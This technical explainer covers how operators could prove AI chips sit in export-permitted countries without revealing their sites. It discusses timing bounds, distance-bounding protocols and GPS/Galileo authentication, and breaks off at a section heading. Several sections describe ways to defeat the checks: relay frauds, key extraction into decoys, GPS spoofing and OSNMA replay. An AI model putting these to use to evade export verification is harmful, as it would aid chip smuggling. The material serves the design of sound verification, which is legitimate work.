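# Proving That an AI Chip Is in a Permitted Country Without Revealing Its Site

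## What a coarse location claim says and what can prove it

A company that runs a data center outside the United States may have to show that its AI chips are in a country where US export rules allow them, but may still want to keep the building's address private. AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips. A coarse location claim, such as "in Japan" or "not in China", is a statement that a chip is inside or outside a large region, usually a country, with no finer detail. It is hard to let a distrustful official thousands of kilometers away check such a claim without revealing the site.

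The distrust has a basis in the usual smuggling route, which Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or some other third country imports the chips legally, someone relabels them, and they go on to China. The declared destination is true until the chips leave for China. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reported that there was no way to know where a chip was or who owned it after export, and listed this as an unsolved technical problem.

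### Who could learn the site

An operator can have honest reasons for keeping its site secret, and they depend on who would learn the location. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers the controls, often knows a good deal already, because exporters list quantities and end users in license applications and shipment filings. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that these records show cumulative shipments, not which chips are in a building today. The government keeps shipment filings from the public for commercial and national-security reasons. So an operator may be willing to let BIS have its address but object to anyone else having it.

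Sharing locations with the chip maker is more awkward because it also supplies the operator's rivals, and a running record of where customers keep their machines would be commercially valuable to it. Buyers abroad may have more serious security concerns. Transformer reported that the Chip Security Act, a US bill on chip tracking, appeared to have added to Chinese officials' doubts about the security of Nvidia's processors. It also reported that Nvidia saw tracking and hidden backdoors as the same problem because both affect overseas customers' trust.

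The companies that run landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places that time a chip's replies, also see those times, which carry information about distance. A host state may not want a foreign agency to hold a list of the computing sites on its soil, especially those that serve its own ministries. Competitors could use such a list to infer an operator's capacity and expansion plans, and attackers could use it to plan theft or sabotage of the power supply. Keeping the list in official hands would not fully solve the problem. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) raises the concern that regulators with too much information about chips, and too much power to restrict their use, could misuse both.

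### Where a chip may be

US export controls on AI chips depend largely on destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and whether an exporter needs a license, and how likely it is to get one, depends on the group. An interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 set the current requirements. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that advanced chips need a license for destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 (with some exceptions), for the United Arab Emirates, and now also for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees too high a risk of diversion. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the total at about 45 countries.

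Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS presumes that it will deny a license for most transactions involving that group or Macau. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of certain lower-performance chips for China and Macau. For D:1, D:4 and the United Arab Emirates, BIS presumes that it will approve the license.

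The permitted region, the set of places where a chip's export authorization allows it to be, therefore differs from chip to chip. The rules cover re-export as well as the first sale, so a chip that a Japanese company imported without a license generally needs one before it moves to Thailand. A company headquartered in the United States can put chips in any of the five newly added countries without a license, as long as the exporter files monthly reports.

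Proof of a chip's location settles only part of compliance because it doesn't show who is using the chip. Quartz (2026) covered BIS guidance confirming that a firm with its headquarters or parent company in China needs a license for these chips even for an office in Malaysia. The November rule also covers renting computing power. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters need a license to supply any data center, wherever it is, that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed can come under this requirement if their use changes. Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat the location of a chip, the identity of its user and the purpose of its use as three separate things to verify.

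### A key in the chip and a clock somewhere else

A location check must first establish the chip's identity, since a proof about the wrong chip is worthless. Labels are poor evidence of identity. In 2026, US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for an alleged conspiracy to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme involved setting out non-working replica servers for inspection, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that had already gone to China.

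Attestation identifies a chip with cryptography instead of a sticker. Each chip holds a secret number, its private key, and a verifier holds the matching public key. The chip signs a message with its private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature came from that chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 already contains a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor, that could perform this attestation for location checks.

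A landmark server sends the chip a challenge, which is a fresh, unpredictable random number, and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and sends it back. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. The signature identifies the chip that replied, and the elapsed time limits how far away it could be. Cryptographers call the operator making the claim the prover and the party checking it the verifier. The verifier might be BIS, the exporter or an auditor.

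All of this depends on the private key staying secret, and the chip's owner is the person best placed to extract it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* observes that chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders. Here, the user is the possible adversary. An owner who could read the key could load it onto a second chip in a permitted country and have that chip respond instead. The defense is hardware that signs with the key and never releases it. Avellar and Grunewald also caution that timed checks cannot locate a chip between export and installation, because a chip in a crate cannot sign anything.

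### Soundness and privacy

*Soundness* means that the verifier rejects false claims. An operator whose chip is in Shanghai should be unable to get the claim "in Japan" accepted, whatever it does with its cables and software. *Privacy* means that a true claim reveals only the region. A verifier that accepts "in Japan" should be unable to tell whether the chip is in Osaka or Sapporo.

A check can be sound or private without being both. A letter from the operator's lawyer stating that the chips are in Japan reveals nothing else, but it proves very little. An inspector who walks along the racks and tests the machines gets strong evidence but also learns the address. Cryptographers also require completeness, which means that true claims pass. Without that requirement, a check that rejected everybody would count as perfectly sound and private. Completeness matters here because some of the choices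 below increase soundness by rejecting honest operators.

### The delay bound

The time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply is the round-trip time, or RTT. During it a signal covers the distance *d* between landmark and chip twice. If no signal can travel faster than some speed *v*, the round trip takes at least 2*d*/*v*, and rearranging gives the delay bound:

*d* ≤ *v* × RTT / 2

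Light in ordinary optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, so an RTT of 1 ms means the chip is at most 100 km away. In a vacuum, light travels about 300 km per millisecond, so the same RTT means the chip is at most 150 km away.

Only the vacuum figure is a strict physical limit. Light travels about a third slower in glass, but microwave links and hollow-core fiber send signals through air at close to the vacuum speed. If a chip 140 km from a landmark replied over a microwave link, the RTT could be as low as 0.93 ms. A verifier who assumed ordinary fiber would wrongly conclude that the chip was within 93 km. Calculating with the vacuum speed, 300 km per millisecond, avoids this error.

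However, when Brass and Aarne tried the vacuum speed on real measurements in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, they estimated that it might fail to clear honest chips in more than half of cases. Their worked example shows how much the choice of speed matters. They imagine a landmark in Osaka and two chips that a Japanese company has bought, one installed in Tokyo and the other resold to a data center in Shanghai. They give one-way times of 4.665 ms for Tokyo and 24.24 ms for Shanghai. The table doubles these into RTTs and adds the vacuum bound and the approximate true distance.

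| Chip's real site | RTT to Osaka | Bound at fiber speed | Bound at vacuum speed | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 9.33 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km | about 400 km |
| Shanghai | 48.48 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km | about 1,360 km |

If the signal is assumed to travel at fiber speed, the Tokyo chip's circle does not reach China, and IAPS concludes that it is implausible for the chip to be there. If the signal could travel at vacuum speed, the circle includes Shanghai, and the timing alone no longer supports that conclusion. IAPS considers it difficult for a cheater to send a signal faster than fiber over such distances, because converting it between fiber and radio or laser takes time at each end. That seems likely, but it is a judgment about what smugglers can do, and the vacuum bound does not depend on it. A landmark in Tokyo itself, which the example deliberately leaves out, would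 probably make the choice of speed unimportant.

Leased private fiber, often called dark fiber, lets a signal avoid the congestion and detours of the public internet, so it can defeat a scheme that estimates distance from typical internet delays. The fiber-speed bound still holds, because the signal can't travel faster than light does in glass.

### Nearness can be proven, absence cannot

A short RTT proves that the chip is near, but a long one proves nothing about where it is. An RTT consists of the unavoidable travel time, 2*d*/*v*, plus any delays from roundabout routes, router queues, the chip's signing time, and deliberate pauses. These delays can't be less than zero, but they have no maximum. The Tokyo chip in the table would produce the Shanghai reading if its operator delayed each reply by 39 ms.

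This can happen without any cheating. IAPS cites average RTTs of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai and about 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is. It also describes a packet that traveled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York via Stockholm and Munich, compared with a straight-line distance of roughly 7,500 km.

A verifier therefore has to treat a slow reply as a failure to prove the claim. IAPS recommends a hard cutoff in milliseconds, past which the verifier cannot rule out a restricted location, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that regulators could then assume the chip is in one. Under that policy, a smuggler gains nothing by adding delay, but an honest operator with a congested line would have to explain the slow reply.

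The asymmetry matters most for claims of the form "not in China". A landmark in Shanghai might expose a careless smuggler whose chip replies quickly, but it can't prove that a chip is outside China, because a nearby chip can also reply slowly. Delay can prove that a chip is outside the embargoed region only by proving that it is inside a permitted area. This requires a landmark on permitted ground and a reply fast enough that the circle around the landmark contains no embargoed territory. If the nearest such territory is *s* kilometers from the landmark, the RTT must be below 2*s*/*v*.

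That condition is easy to meet for a landmark in Brazil. IAPS gives the harder case of Gdańsk, which is about 100 km from the Russian city of Kaliningrad. To exclude Kaliningrad, a landmark in Gdańsk needs a reply in under 1 ms if signals travel at the speed of light in fiber, or under about 0.67 ms if they travel at its speed in a vacuum. Excluding all of Russia requires an even faster reply, because the border is closer than the city.

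Proving that a chip is in Japan requires more than proving that it is not in China. The whole circle, or the overlap of circles from several landmarks, has to fit inside the country or at least touch no other land. The 933 km circle around Osaka misses China but covers South Korea and part of North Korea, so at fiber speed it supports only the claim that the chip is not in China. To rule out North Korea, IAPS relies on the country's poor internet connections, which are circumstantial evidence. The method may not work at all for small states. Central Singapore lies roughly 20 km from Malaysia, so a landmark there would need a signed reply within about 0.13 ms.

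Tighter circles also reduce privacy. Whoever runs the landmark can infer from a reading precise enough to exclude Kaliningrad that the chip is in or around Gdańsk, when the operator meant to disclose only that it is in Poland. Transformer describes delay checks as not revealing exact locations. That is fair for a single reading, but it is a weaker promise than revealing only the region. IAPS puts the precision of delay methods at about 10 km to 1,000 km, and expects that many landmarks close to an area of interest might narrow the location to a single data center. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else, could keep the measurements from BIS or an auditor, though some device still has to take them.

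## Distance bounding and the relay frauds it faces, from 1987

A fast and correctly signed reply shows that the chip's private key is near the landmark. This proves that the chip is there too only if the key and the chip cannot be separated. Cryptographers have worked on this problem since 1987, originally with passports and credit cards in mind.

### Mafia fraud and terrorist fraud

In the mid-1980s, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir designed a protocol that lets a card prove it holds a secret number without revealing it. The *New York Times* quoted Shamir as saying that he could use such a card a million times in a Mafia-owned store and the owners still could not impersonate him. At the CRYPTO conference in 1987, Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio showed in *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol* that the owners could impersonate him the first time he paid.

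Desmedt and his coauthors described an attack they called the mafia fraud. In their example, a customer pays in a restaurant whose owner belongs to a gang. Another gang member stands in a jeweler's shop with a fake card, which a hidden radio links to the restaurant's terminal. The jeweler's terminal sends a challenge to the fake card, the radio carries it to the restaurant, and the restaurant's terminal passes it to the customer's real card. The answer goes back the same way. The jeweler, who checks the card but not the buyer's face, sells the gang a diamond and bills the restaurant customer. The gang never learns the card's secret number and breaks no cryptography, because every answer comes from the real card.

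The customer in that story is a victim. *Secure Implementation of Identification Systems* (Bengio, Brassard and colleagues, 1991) describes a fraud in which the person being impersonated helps willingly. A traveler wants to enter a country under somebody else's name, and the real holder of that identity answers the customs officer's challenges over a hidden radio link. The paper calls this the terrorist fraud because it would be disastrous if the traveler were a terrorist. The helper never hands over the secret, so the traveler cannot use the identity again without the helper's cooperation.

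Many people had suggested that the two sides should identify each other, but Bengio and colleagues pointed out that the conspirators can forward the identifying messages too. They instead proposed keeping the card in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, until the exchange is over. That works at a border post, but for an AI chip it would require an on-site inspection, which would reveal the address.

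Both papers also discuss the risk that people will lend out their secrets. Desmedt and his coauthors observed that the protocol identifies a secret, not a person, so Alice can rent her secret to Brigitte and have a perfect alibi while Brigitte travels as Alice. Bengio and colleagues concluded that an authority should issue tamper-proof identity cards that never reveal their secrets, even to their owners. The attestation key in an AI chip follows the same principle. Bengio and colleagues added that an owner could still rent out the whole card, and that only very frequent identity checks, which they associated with a police state, would make this hard. Such checks are easier to accept when applied to servers instead of citizens.

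### Brands and Chaum's timed bits

*Distance-Bounding Protocols* (Brands and Chaum, 1994) uses timing instead of the cage to detect relays. A relay has to carry messages over some distance, which takes time. But the card's own computation also takes time. If a card needs several milliseconds to compute an answer and the verifier doesn't know exactly how many, the uncertainty in distance amounts to hundreds of kilometers, so timing can't show whether the card is in the room.

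Brands and Chaum therefore timed only the exchange of single bits, which needs almost no computation, and left the signature until afterwards. Their version for a prover that the verifier does not trust has the following steps.

1. The prover picks *n* random bits, M₁ to Mₙ, and sends the verifier a commitment to them. A commitment is a sealed value, such as a cryptographic hash, that the prover cannot change later and the verifier cannot yet read.
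2. The verifier picks *n* random challenge bits, C₁ to Cₙ, sends the first one and starts its clock.
3. The prover immediately returns Rᵢ = Cᵢ ⊕ Mᵢ. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or": the result is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The verifier stops the clock, and the two sides repeat this for every remaining bit.
4. The prover opens the commitment and signs the whole list of challenges and replies with its long-term private key.
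5. The verifier checks the commitment, the signature, every reply and every round-trip time.

If the sealed bits are 1011 and the challenges are 0110, for example, the correct replies are 1101.

A distant prover might try to look closer by sending each reply before the challenge arrives. It doesn't yet know Cᵢ, so it has to guess Rᵢ and is right half the time. Without the commitment, the prover could send any bit and afterwards claim whichever value of Mᵢ made it correct.

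The signature protects against outsiders. A gang member standing beside the verifier could send guessed challenges to the real prover ahead of time, learn the sealed bits from the replies, and then answer the verifier instantly and correctly. But the real prover signs the challenges it received, so the signed list will not match the verifier's unless the gang guessed every challenge correctly.

Either way, the cheat must guess correctly *n* times in a row, so its chance of success is (1/2)ⁿ. For *n* = 32, that is about one in 4.3 billion.

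### Contactless cards and the cheaper protocol of 2005

By 2005 many ticketing and building-access systems used contactless cards, which were vulnerable to the fraud that Desmedt and his coauthors had described. Hancke and Kuhn (2005), in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol*, give such cards a nominal range of 10 cm to 1 m. A reader treats a successful exchange as evidence that the card is within that range. If one device imitates a card beside the reader and another imitates a reader beside the victim, the reader will report that a distant card is nearby.

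More careful timing of the existing cards would not have helped, because the distance resolution of a radio channel is roughly the speed of light divided by its bandwidth. Cards that follow one common standard, ISO 14443 A, send data over about 300 kHz, which gives a resolution of about 1 km for a card that should be within 1 m. Hancke and Kuhn proposed sending the timed bits as very short ultra-wideband pulses, which can resolve distances of 30 cm or less. They ruled out ultrasound, which is slow enough for cheap hardware to time accurately, because an attacker could link the two places with much faster radio signals. The same reasoning favors using the speed of light in a vacuum to bound a chip's distance.

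A contactless card has no battery and very little computing power, so Hancke and Kuhn also simplified the protocol. The card and the reader share a secret key. The reader sends a fresh random number, and both sides feed that number and the key into a function that produces two rows of *n* bits. This step can take several milliseconds because the reader does not time it. In the fast phase that follows, the card answers each challenge bit with the next bit from the first row if the challenge is 0, or from the second row if it is 1, and destroys the bit it did not send. The protocol needs no final signature, because only someone with the key could have produced the right bits.

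Leaving out the signature makes guessing easier. An attacker can again question the card ahead of time with guessed challenges. When a guess is right, which happens half the time, the attacker already has the correct reply. When it is wrong, the card has destroyed the bit the attacker needed, but a random reply will still be correct half the time. The chance of passing one round is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and the chance of passing all n rounds is (3/4)ⁿ. A dishonest card that is too far away has the same odds, because it holds both rows and can reply early in the half of the rounds where the two bits are equal, but has to guess in the rest.

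With *n* = 32, an attacker against Hancke and Kuhn's protocol succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts. At one attempt an hour, success would take about 14 months on average, compared with about 490,000 years for Brands and Chaum's protocol, although any sensible verifier would notice the thousands of failures first. Hancke and Kuhn's protocol needs 78 rounds to be at least as hard to guess as 32 rounds of Brands and Chaum's.

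The shared key has another drawback. Hancke and Kuhn state that their protocol proves nothing to a third party, since a reader that knows the key could have fabricated the exchange. If a landmark company shared a key with each chip, BIS would have to trust the company's entire account of the exchange. A signature from the chip would at least prove that the chip took part, but BIS would still depend on the landmark's clock for the time.

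*How long should the verifier wait?* *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026), which recommends distance bounding for payment cards, car keys and access control, gives the cutoff for Hancke and Kuhn's protocol as

*t*(cutoff) = 2*d*/*c* + *t*(processing)

where *d* is the greatest distance that the verifier will accept, *c* is the speed of light and the last term is the time that the prover needs to produce its reply. A cheat with faster hardware doesn't need all of that time and can spend the rest on distance. An unnecessary allowance of 20 nanoseconds for a card is worth 3 m.

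### Four frauds

In distance fraud, a distant prover acts alone and tries to look closer by replying early. Brands and Chaum's protocol and Hancke and Kuhn's both reduce distance fraud and mafia fraud to guessing, but neither stops terrorist fraud. In Brands and Chaum's protocol, the prover can give the sealed bits to an accomplice near the verifier, let the accomplice handle the timed exchange, and sign the result from far away. The accomplice learns only random bits that are useless afterwards. In Hancke and Kuhn's, the prover can hand over the two rows for one session, and the accomplice cannot derive the key from them. Hancke and Kuhn say they assume the prover has no nearby helper.

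In 2012, Cremers, Rasmussen and colleagues added distance hijacking to these frauds in *Distance Hijacking Attacks on Distance Bounding Protocols*. In this attack, a distant cheat exploits an unwitting honest neighbor of the verifier. In Brands and Chaum's protocol, for instance, the neighbor could perform the timed exchange for its own purposes, and the cheat could then replace the neighbor's signature with its own. Cremers and colleagues found that many proposed protocols were vulnerable. One repair is to put the prover's name inside the commitment, so that nobody else can claim the timed bits. In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, the replies already depend on a particular key, so the neighbor's replies would not match the cheat's key.

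| Fraud | Who is honest, apart from the verifier | Who is near the verifier | Who holds the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance fraud | Nobody | Nobody | The distant prover |
| Mafia fraud | The prover | A stranger to the prover | The distant prover |
| Terrorist fraud | Nobody | The prover's accomplice | The distant prover, who does not share it |
| Distance hijacking | A bystander | The bystander | The distant prover; the bystander has a different key |

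### When the owner of the chip is the cheat

These definitions treat a card and its owner as one prover. An AI chip and its owner are better treated separately, because the owner may want to cheat while the chip still replies only as its maker designed. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for checking chips through a 5G radio inside the chip's package, assumes that the owner controls the software, network, power supply and building but cannot tamper with the package. Like the gang in the restaurant, such an owner can forward questions to an honest device and carry away the answers. When a smuggler relays challenges to their own chip, the attack therefore has the structure of a mafia fraud, even though the smuggler is the one making the location claim.

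Suppose the chip is in Shanghai and the smuggler puts a relay computer next to the landmark in Osaka. The challenge still has to travel about 1,360 km to Shanghai and the signed reply has to travel back, which takes at least 13.6 ms over fiber. The relay may give the traffic a Japanese network address, but it can only add delay, so it cannot make the chip look closer than it is. This holds as long as the key stays in the chip and the chip has to use the key after it receives the challenge.

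It also assumes a strict cutoff, but honest reply times vary, and the verifier has to accept the slow replies too. Rajaraman and colleagues estimate the longest relay that could go undetected by applying the delay bound, at fiber speed, to the gap between the cutoff and the fastest honest reply. In their simulation of a 5G cell with no other traffic, that gap was 2.60 ms, which gives 260 km. The simulated verifier rejected every reply that came through a 300 km relay. They call this an empirical estimate, not a security guarantee. The verifier would also have to allow for variation in the reply times of real GPUs.

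The cutoff in that simulation rejects one honest reply in a thousand, so a single slow reply is weak evidence of a relay. Rajaraman and colleagues would flag a chip only if it missed the cutoff at least nine times in 1,000 rounds. If honest misses are independent of each other, this rule raises a false alarm about once in a million sets of 1,000 rounds. A relay short enough to miss the cutoff only occasionally would still accumulate misses over time.

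Distance fraud is a minor concern for the landmark check in which the chip signs a random number while the clock is running, because the chip would have to sign a long random number before receiving it, and such a number is impossible to guess. Terrorist fraud and distance hijacking are no easier, because a device in Osaka can only give the timed reply if it has the right chip's key. The drawback is that the measured time includes the signing time. Moving the signature out of the timed part, as Brands and Chaum did, would make the measurement tighter, but the timed replies would then be bits that somebody else could send. The owner might extract those bits from the chip and give them to a machine in Osaka, or let another chip in Osaka take part in the timed exchange. For a claim about a country, accepting some signing delay seems better unless the chip can keep the timed bits secret.

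The key's location within the machine also matters, because the landmark measures the distance to whichever part signs the challenge. If that part is a separate security module or a network card, an owner could leave it in Osaka and run the processor in Shanghai. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore put the radio, the cryptographic engine and the processor in one package. They argue that any other arrangement leaves a link between radio and key that an owner can lengthen. Ordinary landmark checks send the reply through the host computer and its network card, which makes the timing less precise but does not separate the key from the processor, provided that the processor itself produces the signature.

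### Making help cost the prover its key

Cryptographers have also tried to stop terrorist fraud by making it risky for the prover to help an accomplice. *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge to Avoid Real-Time Attacks* ties the timed bits to the prover's private key, so an accomplice who could answer every challenge could also work out the key.

In a toy version with a 32-bit key, the prover picks a random bit *k* for each key bit *x* and calculates *e* = *x* ⊕ *k*. The verifier challenges the prover to send either *k* or *e*. Either bit alone reveals nothing about *x*, but both together reveal it, since *k* ⊕ *e* = *x*. The prover makes commitments beforehand that let the verifier check that the bits belong to the prover's key.

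The accomplice has no time to ask the prover which bit to send, so it needs both bits for each round. Withholding a few bits doesn't help the prover much. Suppose the prover gives the accomplice both bits for 24 of the 32 rounds and only one bit for the other eight. The accomplice then passes with probability (3/4)⁸, or about 10%, but it also learns 24 bits of the key and can test the 256 remaining possibilities against the public key.

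All this assumes that the prover would never give up its private key, which is reasonable if the same key protects the prover's bank account. That reason does not apply to the owner of an AI chip, because the key belongs to the chip and the owner is not supposed to have it.

If the chip keeps *k* and *e* inside, the owner has nothing to pass on, and the threat of losing the key is unnecessary. That threat deters a human prover, but a dishonest chip owner wants the key. If a flaw exposes both values, the owner can combine them to recover the chip's signing key and copy it to a decoy that will pass every later check. With Brands and Chaum's protocol, the same flaw would do less harm, because the owner would get the random bits for only one session and would have to steal new ones each time.

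The deterrent might have some effect if the chip's key also protected something the owner valued, such as its customers' encrypted data. Even then, it would only deter an owner that didn't trust its accomplice, and a smuggling company can run the machine in Osaka itself. The main defense for AI chips is still tamper-resistant hardware, which here has to protect the timed bits as well as the key.

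### When the key leaves the chip

An attacker who extracts the chip's key can defeat the location check by putting a copy in a decoy, because the landmark then measures the distance to the decoy. Placing copies near several landmarks would be worse, because cryptographers have proved that timing classical messages cannot by itself rule out several colluding devices posing as one.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, consider this a realistic threat. Nvidia's Confidential Compute, the security system that holds the attestation keys, was not designed to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access, and they warn that an attacker with specialized laboratory equipment might be able to extract a key. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 1,000 chips would have to repeat the attack 1,000 times. The cost per chip therefore matters, perhaps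 more than whether extraction is possible at all. IAPS distinguishes adversaries who spend heavily but want to avoid being caught, such as shell companies, from those who don't care about being caught, such as intelligence agencies. It calls for provably secure hardware or software to counter the second kind.

Tee and Happel propose to identify a chip by small manufacturing differences, which an owner cannot copy as it could copy a key. Their test program makes the many processing units of a GPU race to update a shared counter. The order in which the units succeed differs between GPUs and serves as a fingerprint. The landmark sends a new random number each time, which changes the race, so an owner cannot reuse an old result. They ran the program 480 times on 24 rented Nvidia H200s and matched the fingerprint to the right GPU in 98.8% of cases. When they ran it twice and kept the better match,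 they identified the right GPU every time.

These results are promising, but they come from very few chips. Tee and Happel say they still need to test whether fingerprints remain stable as chips age, move and change temperature, and whether an adversary could simulate them. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) also combines a hardware fingerprint with timing. It describes its guarantees as weaker than those of a cryptographic identity and presents the method as a check for cooperative hosts.

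Timing may be the harder problem. Each run of Tee and Happel's program takes about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark has to subtract from the response time to get the travel time. If the running time varied by 1%, or 29 ms, the uncertainty at vacuum speed would be 4,350 km. An owner who sped up the chip by 0.1% would make it seem 435 km closer to the landmark. Hancke and Kuhn avoided this kind of error by finishing the slow calculation before starting the clock, which worked because the results stayed inside the card. A GPU fingerprint comes out as ordinary data on a computer that the owner controls. If the GPU computed the fingerprint before the timed phase, the owner could send it to an accomplice near the landmark and commit terrorist fraud without needing access to a key.

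## Why GPS, IP address databases and Wi-Fi cannot vouch for a chip

A phone can find its position from satellites and nearby Wi-Fi, and a website can estimate a visitor's country from their IP address, both without landmark servers or timed challenges. But engineers designed these methods for users who want an accurate location. They can't vouch for an AI chip held by a smuggler, who wants to show a false location and controls the antenna, the network connection and the building.

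### Satellite signals

Each GPS satellite carries an atomic clock and broadcasts the time and its orbit. A receiver works out its distance from each satellite by noting when the signal arrives. Its own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, which shifts every distance by the same amount. Tippenhauer, Pöpper and colleagues, in *On the Requirements for Successful GPS Spoofing Attacks* (2011), write the measured distance to satellite *i* as

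*R*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ + *c* × δ

where *d*ᵢ is the true distance, *c* is the speed of light and δ is the receiver's clock error. The three coordinates of the position and the clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

Extra delay can only make the chip look farther away in a landmark check, but it can make a GPS receiver calculate a false position. If every satellite signal arrives equally late, the receiver gets the right position and the wrong time. If only some arrive late, the calculated position moves, so anyone who controls the delays can choose where the chip appears to be. The verifier therefore has to trust that the signals traveled straight from the satellites to an antenna beside the chip.

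Ordinary civil GPS gives a receiver no way to check that the signals it receives are genuine. The signal codes and message formats are public, and the signals reach the ground with less than a quadrillionth of a watt, so a small transmitter nearby can drown them out. Sending false signals to mislead a receiver is called spoofing. *Assessing the Spoofing Threat* (Humphreys, Ledvina and colleagues, 2008) describes a portable spoofer built from about $1,500 of ordinary parts. It lined up its counterfeit signals with the real ones before taking control, so the receiver saw no sudden jump. US rules prohibit transmitting on the GPS frequency, so the team tested the device by combining its output with recorded signals. Humphreys's laboratory later reported in GPS World that no civil receiver it had tested withstood this kind of attack.

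Humphreys and colleagues proposed two software defenses but said they were not spoof-proof. A receiver can watch for data that arrives slightly late, or search for traces of the genuine signal underneath the false one. The second defense works only if the genuine signal still reaches the antenna, which a chip owner can shield or disconnect. The paper mentions a similar case, a fishing skipper who spoofs the monitoring unit on his own boat to fish in forbidden waters, and he doesn't have to hide his equipment from anyone on board.

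Signing a position report does not protect against GPS spoofing. Tippenhauer and colleagues describe a cargo truck with a GPS unit in a tamper-proof case that sends authenticated reports to a monitoring center. A thief who spoofs the satellite signals can steal the truck while the unit signs reports of a false position. An AI chip that signed GPS coordinates with its attestation key would have the same weakness.

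Tippenhauer and colleagues suggest mounting several GPS receivers a known distance apart. A spoofer with one antenna makes them all calculate the same position, which reveals the attack. This works well on the deck of a ship, where an attacker has to transmit from outside. But Tippenhauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls the input to each antenna separately can imitate any location, and the owner of a data center has that control.

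GPS checks would also be difficult for honest operators. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that satellite signals often can't get through data-center walls. An operator would probably need a roof antenna and a cable down to the servers, which a cheat could tamper with. Interference from someone else's transmitter could also make a data center in Gdańsk, for example, fail a GPS check even if its operator is honest. The European Commission (2025) reported that a growing number of users, including in civil aviation, experienced position errors of hundreds of kilometers every day, particularly around the Baltic Sea, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East.

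### What Galileo's authentication adds

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, now lets civil users check where its messages come from. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* dates the start of the operational service to July 24, 2025. OSNMA works in three steps:

1. A satellite broadcasts its navigation data with a short authentication code, calculated from the data and a key that is still secret.
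2. After a delay, the satellite broadcasts the key.
3. The receiver checks that the key belongs to the same chain as earlier keys, recalculates the code and compares it with the one it received.

A forger cannot produce the code in time because the key is still secret when the code is due. Anyone can produce it once the key is released, so the receiver needs a roughly correct clock to reject messages that arrive later.

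OSNMA authenticates the content of the message, but the calculated position also depends on when the signal arrives. In *Cryptography Is Not Enough*, Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues (2022) delayed individual satellite signals without changing their messages, which moved a commercial receiver's calculated position by almost 4,000 km. Their equipment produced the false signals in less than 24 milliseconds, well before OSNMA releases the key. Commercial receivers could not yet check the signatures, so the experiment used ordinary signals. The paper's conclusion about OSNMA therefore rests on the argument that unchanged messages would still pass the check. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026) also states that OSNMA does not prevent such replays.

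*Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) shows how to attack the receiver's clock instead. If the clock is set back to the time of an old recording, the receiver will accept the recording as current. A chip could defend itself by sending a random challenge to a landmark server and getting back a signed time, which would be wrong by no more than the round-trip time. But an exporter with landmark servers could use them to time the chip's replies instead of relying on satellite signals.

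Galileo is also preparing a Signal Authentication Service, which encrypts the signals that receivers use to measure distance. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* describes a two-hour test on September 16, 2026, in which receivers in Norway and the Netherlands found their positions from five satellites. The service still has to be validated in 2027. It should make signals much harder to forge, but an attacker can relay a signal without decrypting it. Tippenhauer and colleagues reached that conclusion about military GPS, which also uses secret codes.

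Relaying does change the clock error. Sending satellite signals from Osaka to Shanghai over fiber would delay them all by at least 6.8 ms. A receiver that already knew the time to within a millisecond could notice the delay, but only if the owner couldn't reset its clock.

Strong jamming can still prevent honest operators' receivers from using OSNMA. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) reports a Finnish study that found jamming degraded OSNMA. If the verifier treats missing authentication as a failure, honest operators in areas with heavy jamming will fail more often.

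The owner can also falsify the location without touching the radio signals. OSNMA lets the receiver check that the data came from Galileo, but the receiver passes its coordinates to a computer the owner controls, where the owner can replace them. Sending the verifier the original Galileo messages would not help, because receivers across a large part of the Earth get the same ones. Signing the coordinates inside tamper-resistant hardware would stop the owner from replacing them, but not from feeding spoofed signals to the antenna.

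A genuine GPS reading is usually accurate to within a few meters. An operator that sends one to prove its chip is in Japan also reveals which building the chip is in, unless it uses another protocol to hide the coordinates.

### Address databases and the proxy problem

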